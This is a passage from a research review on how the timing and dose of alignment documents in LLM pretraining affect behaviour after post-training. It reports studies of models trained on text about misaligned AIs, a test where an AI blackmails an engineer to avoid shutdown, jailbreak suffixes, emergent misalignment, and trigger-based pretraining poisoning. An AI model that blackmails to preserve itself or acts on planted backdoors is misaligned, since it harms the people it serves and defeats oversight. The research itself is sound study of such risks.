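Saturation can explain part of the first gap. A model that already avoids the misaligned option more than 90 per cent of the time has little room to improve, so ten times as many documents might make no visible difference. But saturation would make the two results equal, and the larger number of documents gave a worse result. Saturation also can't apply to the documents about misaligned AIs, because 51 per cent is far below the maximum.

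Another possibility is that the late documents had less effect on models that had already trained on many similar ones. Chang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments, where later encounters with a passage had less effect. A model trained on millions of documents about misaligned AIs can predict the next one fairly accurately, so training on it produces a smaller gradient.

This alone would only make the second dose add less. For the total to be smaller, the model would also have to lose some of the behaviour while remaining good at predicting the documents. That may be possible, since a model can learn what a type of document contains without applying it to its own answers. The Hubble models did this with the characters in the chats they had memorized. Comparing the models' loss on unseen documents of the same type at the start of midtraining would test the first half of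 this explanation, but Tice and colleagues do not report this comparison.

The model that had been trained on documents about misaligned AIs throughout pretraining became substantially less misaligned over the first 2,000 steps of midtraining (8.4 billion tokens), even though the density of such documents stayed the same. The researchers call this unexpected and found no obvious error in their setup that would explain it.

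Two things besides the text changed at that point. The learning rate rose from 0.000012 to as much as 0.000225, almost twentyfold, which could have overwritten part of what the model had learned. The model also began training on multiple-choice questions, so its answers before midtraining may have been a poor measure of its tendencies. If the higher learning rate caused the decline, the model was forgetting even though it was still training on the documents. But unreliable early answers would produce a similar curve without any forgetting.

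Density can't explain the gap, because it was the same in both conditions. Unreliable answers are a more plausible explanation. If the models trained on documents throughout were worse at two-choice questions in general, their rates would move towards 50 per cent, which is the direction of both gaps. After post-training, these models scored only 54 and 55 per cent on a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, compared with 66 per cent for the model trained without inserted documents. But the midtraining-only models scored 58 per cent, which is hardly better. And a model that was mostly guessing would not choose the misaligned action in 40 per cent of the textbook questions, the same rate as the model without inserted documents.

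Finally, the difference could be due to chance. The error margins, mostly 1 or 2 points, cover different versions of the prompt but not different training runs. Tice and colleagues could not repeat any full runs because each takes about 20,000 GPU-hours. The models trained on the documents throughout also received the rest of their data in a different order from the others. Still, the midtraining-only model moved further in all three available pairs (aligned documents in the full corpus, aligned documents in the filtered corpus, and misaligned documents), and on both sets of questions. If the direction in each pair were random, all three would come out this way one time in eight.

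The third prediction from the forgetting curves, that an early dose does not weaken the effect of an equal late dose, failed in the only direct comparison for a behavioural trait. The 16-point gap is too large to ignore, but it needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that early documents make a base model less responsive to late ones.

### The order changes after post-training

Tice and colleagues gave all models the same post-training. They fine-tuned each model on 2.15 million conversations, about 4 billion tokens in two passes, and then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The safety examples in these data mostly concern users who ask for something harmful. They rarely deal with deception or power-seeking by the AI itself, which the test measures.

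The next table shows the percentage of misaligned choices afterwards. Column headings in quotation marks are system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the question. "HHH" stands for "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant."

| Documents | Article questions, no system prompt | "AI assistant" | "Helpful AI assistant" | "HHH" | Textbook questions, no system prompt |
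|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 29.2 |
| Aligned, throughout | 13.2 | 12.4 | 14.1 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 24.2 | 20.2 | 22.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 |
| Aligned, continued pretraining only | 15.2 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 9.4 | 12.6 |
| Misaligned, throughout | 26.9 | 26.8 | 24.6 | 20.9 | 19.0 |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 44.6 | 46.8 | 46.3 | 42.3 | 37.9 |
| Misaligned, continued pretraining only | 45.7 | 47.5 | 47.1 | 42.6 | 39.0 |

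Among the models trained on documents about aligned AIs, the one trained on them throughout had the lowest rate on the article questions after post-training, under every system prompt. Post-training raised its rate by 4 points, compared with 18 for the midtraining-only model and 14 for the continued-pretraining model.

The difference between 13.2 per cent (throughout) and 15.2 per cent (continued pretraining) is about as large as the combined error from the prompts, so the two results are nearly equal. With the filtered corpus, the continued-pretraining model did better without a system prompt (11.9 against 15.6 per cent) but worse with one. A developer can therefore get nearly the same result from half a billion tokens at the end as from 5.5 billion spread over the run.

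Inserting the documents only during midtraining reduces misaligned choices less than inserting them throughout training. Tice and colleagues write that midtraining alone captures most of the benefit, but this depends on the system prompt. With the "HHH" prompt, the midtraining-only model achieves 81 per cent of the throughout model's reduction in misaligned choices. Without a system prompt, it achieves 49 per cent on the article questions and 39 per cent on the textbook questions.

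These results do not simply show that early traits last longer, because the model trained throughout on documents about misaligned AIs ended up less misaligned than the model trained without inserted documents. The difference was 8 points without a system prompt and 13 to 16 points with one. The two models trained on such documents only late remained more misaligned than the model without inserted documents. Compared with inserting documents only during midtraining, inserting them throughout lowered the final misalignment rate by 11 points when they described aligned AIs and by 18 points when they described misaligned ones.

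If the trait had simply persisted, the model that read about misaligned AIs throughout should have become worse, but it became better. Tice and colleagues point to Li and colleagues (2025), who found that early exposure to undesirable text can make the undesirable behaviour easier to remove in post-training. On this view, a model that has read a great deal about AIs in dilemmas has a clearer internal distinction between aligned and misaligned actions, which post-training can use. The behaviour described in the documents still matters, since the model that read about aligned AIs throughout and the one that read about misaligned AIs throughout end up 14 points apart.

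The researchers also tested whether later training would undo the effect. They fine-tuned the post-trained models on another 729 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, which took about 700 steps. The models mostly kept the rates they had at the end of post-training and did not drift back towards those of their base models. This is limited evidence of stability under ordinary further tuning, because the multiple-choice questions came from the midtraining data and the models had already been trained on them twice.

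The researchers fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. Such narrow training can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations too, an effect called emergent misalignment. This happened in all four models, and no pretraining mix consistently protected against it. The documents about aligned AIs had changed how the model usually behaved but had not made that behaviour hard to overturn.

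### Safety data that starts at different times and never stops

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when they started adding safety data instead of varying its position. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of educational web text, code, mathematics and synthetic text. They started with only text that a classifier had rated safe, then added safety data after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of the run and kept it in the mix until the end. They trained a fourth model only on safe text throughout.

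To make the safety data, a language model rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers while keeping the facts, and turned the worst pages into conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request. In one version of the experiment, the researchers also marked harmful text with a special tag, inserted at random with a 5 per cent chance at each position. Only the refusals directly show how an assistant should behave, so these data are less purely trait-describing than the documents of Tice and colleagues.

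The tag makes it possible to steer the model's output using its own ability to recognize harmful text. Normally, the program samples each token from the ten most probable ones. A method called SafeBeam instead develops ten candidate continuations in parallel and repeatedly discards the half that the model is most likely to follow with the tag.

Sam and colleagues measured how often the models complied with harmful requests right after pretraining, after instruction tuning with some safety examples, and after one further pass through GSM8K, a set of school math problems unrelated to safety. They also attacked the models with suffixes that an algorithm had optimized to make an answer begin with "Sure". They plot the success rates but don't list them, so the table shows which starting point gave the safest model.

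| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After tuning on mathematics | 0% or 20%, with 20% best | 0% |
| Optimized attack suffixes | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The paper's general conclusion that earlier is better holds best after the mathematics tuning and for SafeBeam. Under ordinary sampling, base models were safest when they were trained only on safe text at first. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from training on general text before the safety data. The base model trained without any safety data was the least safe, although it was also trained on the least harmful text.

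An earlier start also made it easier to distinguish harmful from harmless text using the model's activations. A linear probe trained on 500 examples of each kind worked best on models trained with the tag from the beginning. This may explain the SafeBeam results, because that method depends on how well the model has learned what the tag means. An earlier start led to slightly more refusals of harmless requests with SafeBeam and slightly fewer with ordinary sampling.

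These experiments can't show how long the effect of an early dose lasts, because for all three starting points the safety data stayed in the mix until the end of the run. An earlier start therefore also meant a larger dose, with the data in the mix for 600, 480 or 240 billion tokens of training. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that they did not hold the amount of safety data constant. The amount can't explain every result, since the largest dose did not produce the safest base model under ordinary sampling. But the advantage that models with an early start showed after mathematics tuning could come from the larger dose as easily as from the timing.

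For base models, the results partly fit the prediction that models which see the documents until the end behave alike, whenever they started seeing them. Under ordinary sampling, an extra 360 billion tokens of training with safety data brought no gain. The prediction fits less well under SafeBeam, where the earliest start gave the best results. The spread that Sam and colleagues plot comes from sampling the answers five times, so we again don't know how much two pretraining runs with the same start would differ.

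### An equal dose, spread out or late

Giving every model the same documents would improve on both experiments. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, came close to this with models of up to 3 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. They used a language model to generate short first-person comments on about 10 per cent of the pretraining documents, judging the content by a written set of values. The comments average 53 tokens each and total 2.7 billion tokens. They trained one model with the comments spread throughout training and another with the same comments only in the final phase, when the learning rate falls.

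After identical post-training, the model that had read the comments throughout followed the written values more closely than the late model. On moral dilemmas that the comments never covered, it also chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often. The late model did no better on these dilemmas than a model that had read no comments. But it resisted jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a model into complying with harmful requests, at least as well as the model that had read the comments throughout. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure may strengthen refusals.

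This rules out dose as an explanation, but the conditions also differ in whether the model learned to predict the comments and the commented documents together. The model trained on comments throughout did so, while the late model learned the documents earlier in the run and trained only on the comments in the final phase. In a separate test with smaller models, Minder and colleagues found that comments had little effect on adherence to the written values when the model did not also learn to predict the harmful documents they belonged to. Separating the comments from the documents may therefore explain part of the late model's weakness.

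Combining both placements did no harm in Minder and colleagues' experiments. A model trained on every comment twice, once during the run and once at the end, kept the better values and was more resistant to jailbreaks than the model trained on the comments only once, throughout the run. The apparent interference in Tice and colleagues' experiments is therefore not a general rule, although it appeared in base models, while Minder and colleagues compared post-trained models.

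### Compassion documents that fade within 5,000 examples

Documents placed at the very end can also lose their effect quickly. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a few thousand synthetic documents about animal welfare. These memos, research abstracts and news reports claim, for example, that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. The researchers avoided direct moral instructions and presented concern for animals as part of competent decision-making.

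The compassion test has 26 questions in which animal welfare matters but may not be mentioned, such as how to plan spraying a cornfield. Another language model judges the answers on up to 13 criteria, including whether they suggest less harmful alternatives. For comparison, a second model was trained on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

Before any further training, the model trained on documents scored 76.8 per cent and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40.4 per cent. The researchers then fine-tuned both on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples the scores were 47.9 and 41.7 per cent, and after 5,000 they were 52.2 and 51.7 per cent. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to half a point and was no longer statistically significant.

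That is a fast loss, but the comparison doesn't show that the documents had no lasting effect. The other model's score rose during the same training, even though the new examples had nothing to do with animals, and the researchers suspect that the examples' format caused the rise. A model trained on documents about urban density is the better control. Compared with that model, the one trained on animal documents still showed more compassion towards people after instruction tuning, although its documents never mentioned people. But the drop from 76.8 to 47.9 per cent is hard to explain without substantial forgetting.

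In another experiment, further training with ordinary fine-tuning greatly reduced the compassion scores, while reinforcement learning from a reward model's ratings did not.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh write that adding documents after pretraining may give a lower bound on what the method can achieve, because Tice and colleagues found late placement somewhat less effective. That finding holds for the models after post-training, but late placement had the larger effect in the base models.

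They also note that their result conflicts with that of Tice and colleagues, whose late documents kept much of their effect through fine-tuning. They suspect the order of training explains the difference, because they inserted their documents into a model that had already been instruction-tuned, whereas Tice and colleagues used base models. This fits their main comparison, but fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion in an experiment that started from the base version of Llama, so the order can't be the whole explanation.

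The smaller dose is at least as plausible a reason. The compassion documents contained about 5 million tokens, a hundredth of what Tice and colleagues inserted in midtraining or continued pretraining. The compassion training also changed only a small set of added weights, while the other experiment updated the whole network. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used a single model family and small datasets, and they did not correct for multiple statistical comparisons. They tried only one placement, so their work shows how quickly a late dose can fade but not whether an early one would last longer.

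### The missing early-only condition

None of these experiments trained a model on trait-describing documents only early in pretraining. Tice and colleagues inserted them throughout or late. Sam and colleagues varied the starting point but always continued to the end, and Minder and colleagues' comments that start at the first token also continue throughout training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh started with a finished model, as did the larger tests in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which varied the dose from 1 million to 1 billion tokens. The closest to an early-only test is still Li and Sreedhar's pronoun-rule study, which tested a grammatical habit in tiny models.

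The gap makes it easy to misread claims about "early" alignment. A model trained on the documents throughout pretraining sees them both early and late and, in some experiments, sees far more of them in total. If it does better than a model trained on them only late, the early documents may have helped, but this doesn't show that they would have had any effect without the later ones to maintain it.

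Work on internal representations doesn't answer this question either. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions in a model's activations corresponding to character traits appear early in pretraining and persist through later training. This means that a model can represent a trait early on, but it doesn't show whether the model keeps displaying the trait after the documents describing it stop. A corpus that keeps describing people and characters would maintain such directions even without those documents.

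A first test could reuse the throughout models of Tice and colleagues, which had read 5 billion tokens of documents by the end of pretraining. An experimenter could take one of these models from that point through midtraining without any more of the documents, then compare it with the model that never read any. Midtraining is about 9 per cent of the run, so this would take roughly a tenth of the compute needed to start again. It would show how much of the behaviour survives 50 billion tokens of other text at a renewed learning rate. Comparing the new model with the original, which kept reading about misaligned AIs during midtraining, would also help explain the puzzling decline at that stage.

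The full test would use four runs. The same documents would appear in the first fifth of one run, in the last fifth of another, throughout a third, and not at all in the fourth. The first three runs would contain equal numbers of these documents, as in the Hubble experiments.

The experimenter would also have to measure the behaviour soon after the early window closes. This is harder than testing for a canary, because a model a fifth of the way through pretraining may be unable to answer two-choice questions about complicated dilemmas. One solution is to copy the checkpoint, briefly train the copy on the question format, test it, and continue the main run from the original.

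Each model should then go through the same post-training, with a test before and after. If the early-only model behaves like the model without documents in both tests, the benefit of including documents throughout pretraining depends on the later documents or on the larger total amount. If the two models behave alike before post-training but the early-only model responds better to it, the early documents have a useful effect that tests of the base model don't detect. This second outcome is a serious possibility, given the results of Tice and colleagues for documents about misaligned AIs.

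## Does early or late placement survive post-training better?

Skills survive later fine-tuning better when a developer mixes the relevant data in throughout pretraining than when the model is trained on it only afterwards. This result is fairly consistent in models with up to 1 billion parameters. For traits, evidence of a similar advantage comes mainly from the post-trained models of Tice and colleagues and of Minder and colleagues. Other researchers placed their documents late and didn't compare this with earlier placement. In one of these late-placement studies, the documents' effect outlasted reinforcement learning, and in another, 164 contrary fine-tuning examples nearly eliminated it.

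### Why a lead can disappear in post-training

Testing a base model measures how strongly it shows a behaviour, but not how easily further training removes that behaviour. Suppose a model that read the documents late shows the behaviour 98 per cent of the time (log-odds of 4), and a model that read them throughout pretraining shows it 95 per cent of the time (log-odds of 3). If post-training lowers the late model's log-odds by 3 and the other's by 1, the late model ends at 73 per cent and the other at 88 per cent. The ranking of Tice and colleagues' models reversed in much the same way.

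One reason for such a difference is that the same size of weight change can raise the loss of one model more than that of another, even if both performed equally well before. Near a minimum, moving the weights by a distance d raises the loss by about ½hd², where h is the curvature of the loss surface. If fine-tuning moves both models' weights by 0.5, the loss rises by about 0.125 for a model with curvature 1 and about 0.5 for a model with curvature 4.

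*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* tested a short additional midtraining phase on OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. The phase used a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when they are changed slightly. This reduced forgetting by 31 per cent after post-training on mathematics problems. What survives can therefore depend on the training method as well as on which documents the model reads and when.

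### Mixing a skill into pretraining

*Mix Early, Forget Less* (2026) found that a model retains a skill better if data for that skill make up a few per cent of its pretraining data than if it sees them only after pretraining. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on what appears to be the same project.

The researchers pretrained models on C4, then trained them on a smaller target collection until the loss stopped improving. The target was either MusicPile, which contains text about music, or FLAN, which contains instructions with answers. They then fine-tuned the models on 200 million tokens from either the other collection or ChemPile, a collection about chemistry, and measured the loss on new text of the target kind. The experiments therefore concern skills and knowledge of a field, not traits.

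In the mixed condition, pretraining also included up to one full copy of the target collection. For the 135-million-parameter model, that was at most 0.3 billion tokens alongside 8.7 billion tokens of C4, or 3.3 per cent. For the 1-billion-parameter model, it was at most 1.5 per cent.

Feng and colleagues first varied how much of the music collection the small model was trained on in pretraining, from none to all of it. Right after the focused training on music, the models had almost the same loss on music. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the models trained on more music in pretraining had lower loss on music. Someone who tested the models only before the fine-tuning would have concluded that the early data made no difference.

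However, the mixed models had trained on more music in total, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a fixed amount. Every model now trained on the music collection exactly once, with some of it in pretraining and the rest in the focused stage. Moving more of the collection into pretraining made the model worse on music before the chemistry fine-tuning but better afterwards, which the total amount of music can't explain because it was the same for every model.

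The best split is less clear. Feng and colleagues write that the final loss on music fell consistently as the share in pretraining rose, which would favour putting all the music in pretraining, but they conclude that the best split lies between the two extremes. They plot the losses but don't list the values. Either way, putting all the music after pretraining was not the best choice for retention.

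They then tried many learning rates and other settings, and compared the best combinations of old and new skills each method reached. Mixing gave better combinations in all four pairings of target and fine-tuning data at 135 million parameters. At 1 billion parameters, it helped when the target was music but did not noticeably help the model retain FLAN while learning something new. It did help with Tulu 3, a more modern instruction collection that includes chat, code and safety examples. Instruction data are the closest thing to a trait in these experiments, so the FLAN result is a reason for caution.

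"Early" here means that Feng and colleagues mixed the target data into all of pretraining, including the last part. This is the same condition as Tice and colleagues' models that were trained on the documents throughout.

Datology AI, a company that curates training data, reports a similar advantage from mixing fine-tuning data into pretraining and recommends adding it as early as possible. Its study shares an author with Feng and colleagues' study, so the two are not fully independent.

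Developers can also protect a skill after pretraining. During the focused stage, Feng and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and replay, which keeps a little general text in the training data. Both improved retention in the small model beyond what mixing achieved alone. In the larger model, dropout still helped, but replay did little for the target skill.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, found that a fine-tuning mix containing 1 per cent pretraining data is enough to prevent a model from forgetting its pretraining data. A developer who controls every stage could try replaying trait-describing documents in the same way during the final fine-tuning, but a developer who releases the weights can't count on later users to do so.

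### How early data might protect a skill

Feng and colleagues explain their result with a two-layer linear network. Its behaviour splits into independent features, each with strength s = a · b, where one factor comes from each layer. The gradient for each factor is proportional to the other factor, so a feature with both factors at zero stays at zero, even if it would be useful.

The model has three kinds of features:

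- *Invariant* features have the same ideal strength for all the data.
- *Inconsistent* features matter for all the data, but the target data need a different strength from the rest.
- *Specialized* features matter only for the target data, because other text never activates them.

If pretraining includes no target data (here, music), the specialized features never develop. The focused stage can then lower the loss on music only by changing the inconsistent features, which the chemistry data later change back. If pretraining includes some music, the specialized features develop. Chemistry text does not activate them, so it produces no gradient to change them.

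A network can learn a feature from a small share of target data if the feature is strong. Mixing in a share α of target data gives a feature of strength β an effective strength of αβ. The network learns the feature only if αβ exceeds a threshold that depends on the length of training. With a threshold of 0.1 and a share of 3 per cent, the network would learn a feature of strength 5 (effective strength 0.15) but not one of strength 2 (0.06).

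The argument depends on the missing features being exactly zero. A real network starts from small random weights, so enough training on late data might build the specialized features too. The linear model is also little help in predicting what happens to documents that appear only at the start of pretraining. In that model, only weight decay would shrink a feature that no later text affected, and fine-tuning would shrink it by only about 0.2 per cent over 380 steps if the weight decay was 0.1 and the learning rate 0.00005. But random canaries don't recur in later text either, and models forget them much faster than weight decay alone would imply, so real networks evidently don't keep such features as separate as the linear model does.

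Feng and colleagues also looked for the pattern in OLMo-2-7B, which has public base and instruction-tuned versions. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version on 52 million tokens of chemistry and measured the change in loss on 50,000 examples from its earlier instruction tuning. The model forgot an example less if the base model already predicted it well. Among examples on which the instruction-tuned model had the same loss, it forgot those the base model predicted well about a quarter as much as those the base model predicted poorly. This fits their explanation, but a base model can also predict an example well because the text is simple, and simple text stays predictable after almost any training.

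### Two motives and 164 contrary examples

Late documents can produce a strong behaviour that a little fine-tuning reverses. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents describes clerks who follow a charter that ranks crews by rules such as who has had the fewest voyages this year, and never mentions cost. Another set describes clerks who choose the cheapest crew.

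The researchers trained finished base models on a half-and-half mix of one of these sets and ordinary text, and trained control models on ordinary text alone. All models then received general instruction tuning and 8,192 example assignments in which the charter and the lowest price favoured the same crew, so the models could learn the task from them but not which motive was right. In the test, the charter and the lowest price favoured different crews.

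The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion parameters and chose the charter's crew 90 per cent of the time after training on 190 million tokens of charter documents. When the researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with cases in which the clerk chose the cheaper crew against the charter, the rate fell to 13 per cent. The next table shows the percentage of test cases in which each model chose the charter's crew.

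| Model | Charter tokens | Charter documents | Control | Charter documents, 2% contrary examples | Control, 2% contrary examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | 65 | 22 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 190 million | 75 | 43 | 5 | 10 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | 90 | 37 | 13 | 5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 billion | 89 | not tested | 17 | not tested |

Using more than five times as many documents raised the final rate only from 13 to 17 per cent. Most conditions have a single training run, so small differences in the table mean little.

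The 164 contrary examples were stronger than their 2 per cent share suggests, because they were the only ones that distinguished between the two motives, and all of them favoured price. In the other 8,028 examples, both motives lead to the same answer. The contrary examples also reduced the control model's charter choices from 37 to 5 per cent. In GLM-4.5-Air, the documents had multiplied the odds of a charter choice by about 15 relative to the control, and this fell to nearly 3 after the contrary examples. In the two Gemma models, the advantage over the control disappeared.

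The reverse experiment gave more mixed results. After midtraining on documents about profit-seeking clerks, GLM-4.5-Air chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the control. Adding 164 examples favouring the charter lowered these rates to 46 and 9 per cent, but the gap remained 37 points. In the same test on the Gemma models, little or no difference remained. Baines and colleagues say the contrary examples erased the effect of midtraining, which is accurate for most of their models but not for GLM-4.5-Air.

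The GLM model trained on charter documents did about equally well in a quiz on the charter with or without the contrary examples. In both cases, it recited the charter's criteria and said that it preferred following rules to maximizing profit. But the model with contrary examples usually chose the cheaper crew, and it abandoned the charter more often as the charter's crew became more expensive. Checking whether a trait has survived post-training therefore requires testing the model's decisions as well as asking about its rules.

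None of these models were trained on the documents before midtraining. The experiment shows that the effects of late documents can be fragile, but models trained on documents about the charter throughout pretraining might have changed just as quickly.

### When most of the fine-tuning supports the documents

The documents hold up better when the fine-tuning examples mostly agree with them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that explain a set of intended values, then fine-tuned the models on examples of those values. Baines and colleagues retested the released models in scenarios where an AI agent can act against the people it works for. Qwen2.5-32B took the misaligned action in 67 per cent of cases originally, 48 per cent after fine-tuning alone, and 3 per cent after both documents and fine-tuning. For a newer model, Qwen3-32B, the documents added little, since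 fine-tuning alone had already lowered the rate from 51 to 14 per cent.

Baines and colleagues then trained their own versions and reversed the answers in some of the fine-tuning examples. With 2 per cent reversed, Qwen2.5-32B acted badly in 31 per cent of cases if it had been trained on the documents and in 65 per cent if it had not. With 20 per cent reversed, the model trained on the documents was back at its original rate of 67 per cent. Qwen3-32B needed 80 per cent reversed to return to its original rate. The documents offered real protection, but so few reversed answers still had a striking effect on Qwen2.5-32B, given that the other 98 per cent of the examples supported the documents.

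Li and colleagues also claim that documents change what a model learns from later fine-tuning. In one of their tests, documents connect a liking for cream cheese with either affordability or patriotism, and the fine-tuning teaches only the liking for cream cheese. If the model then also favours affordable products, the documents may have shaped how it interpreted the fine-tuning, or they may have had this effect without it. Baines and colleagues separate the two with an interaction:

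interaction = (effect of the documents with the fine-tuning) − (effect of the documents without it)

If the documents raise a preference by 30 points with the fine-tuning and by 20 points without it, only 10 points come from the interaction between the two. This interaction was clearly positive in six of twelve cases (six models, two values each), marginally positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. Documents can help fine-tuning generalize, but not reliably at this scale.

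### Rules that the fine-tuning leaves out

Post-training can't demonstrate every behaviour a developer wants, so it matters whether documents can teach the rest. Baines and colleagues tested this with fine-tuning examples that always followed the charter, but only five of its seven rules ever decided the outcome. The other two appeared only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air applied these two rules in 53 per cent of the relevant cases, compared with 19 per cent for a control trained without charter documents. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent.

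The documents contained many worked examples of clerks applying the charter. When the researchers replaced them all with general descriptions of the same length, Gemma 3 12B followed the charter in 37 per cent of the main test cases, down from 65 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the control. The way a document presents a trait can therefore matter a great deal, even when the dose and placement stay the same.

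In another experiment, fine-tuning made models less likely to follow certain rules, even though it never contradicted them. The researchers wrote documents about "Python 4", an invented version of the programming language with odd rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. They then fine-tuned the models on solutions that used four of the rules and left out four others. The table shows how often the models followed the four omitted rules in problems designed to call for them.

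| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 75% | 68% | 50% |

Over the same training, the models came to follow the four demonstrated rules 83 to 91 per cent of the time. They may have forgotten the other rules or learned that Python 4 programs look like the ones in the examples. Either way, placing documents late did not protect rules that the fine-tuning left out, although the largest model kept more than the smaller ones.

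### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its answers instead of showing it the right ones. To try it with Gemma 4 26B-A4B, Baines and colleagues trained the base model on the charter documents and added the resulting change in weights to the released chat model. They then rewarded the combined model for correct assignments in cases where charter and price agreed.

When the model answered without reasoning first, it ended up only 8 points more likely than the control to follow the charter, and both mostly chose the cheaper crew. The difference had been much larger after supervised fine-tuning. When the model reasoned first, the documents made a moderate difference before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one after it. The model often reasoned about the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

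*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a better outcome. Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a constitution, a written description of their intended character. Its researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then on ordinary chat examples. In a test where an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although neither the documents nor the stories were about blackmail.

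Kutasov and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had been trained on the constitution documents. Those three started out better and stayed better throughout. But the researchers chose tasks that reward harmless behaviour, so this stage reinforced what the documents taught. The experiment tested whether the benefit survives further safety training, but not whether it survives training that rewards something else. They make no stronger claim, and they warn that their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.

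In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the models that recalled the constitution best also tended to blackmail least, whereas Baines and colleagues' charter models could recite rules that they no longer followed. This is probably because Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned on general chat data, while Baines and colleagues fine-tuned directly on the decision in question, with examples favouring the other motive. But even the Claude models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", so they had not fully applied the description to themselves.

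Baines and colleagues cite other mixed results. Korbak and colleagues (2026), working at OpenAI, found that the effects of midtraining tend to disappear when post-training teaches a model to reason. Cho and colleagues (2026) found benefits in several settings, but weaker ones when a model had to resist pressure. All of these documents came after most or all of pretraining, so early or late placement can't explain why the results differ.

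### Which implanted behaviours outlast alignment training

Unwanted behaviours that a model picks up in pretraining can survive post-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. In each model, 0.1 per cent of the data taught one unwanted behaviour. They then fine-tuned the models to be helpful and harmless and applied direct preference optimization.

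They placed the documents at random points, so this is another experiment in which the documents appear throughout pretraining.

Three of the four kinds of behaviour survived post-training. Models still produced nonsense after a trigger string, repeated their prompt after a trigger, and favoured certain products or false statements without any trigger. Compliance with harmful requests after a trigger did not survive in a usable form, although the trigger still affected the output. The nonsense behaviour lasted even when the inserted documents made up 0.001 per cent of the data, or about 1 million tokens.

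The false and biased beliefs are the closest of the four to a trait, because they affect every conversation on the subject, not only those that contain a trigger. Their survival is evidence that documents that make up only a thousandth of pretraining data can still shape an assistant after post-training. However, each belief was narrow, such as which of two states is larger, and the inserted documents were dialogues that directly demonstrated the biased answer.

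One behaviour may have failed to last because post-training directly countered it, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation. The safety examples trained the models to refuse harmful requests, but nothing in the post-training data corrected a model's view of which printer is better or what it should write after a meaningless string. Souly and colleagues later found that behaviour tied to a trigger also faded quickly once they trained the model to give a different response, but slowly when training continued on ordinary text.
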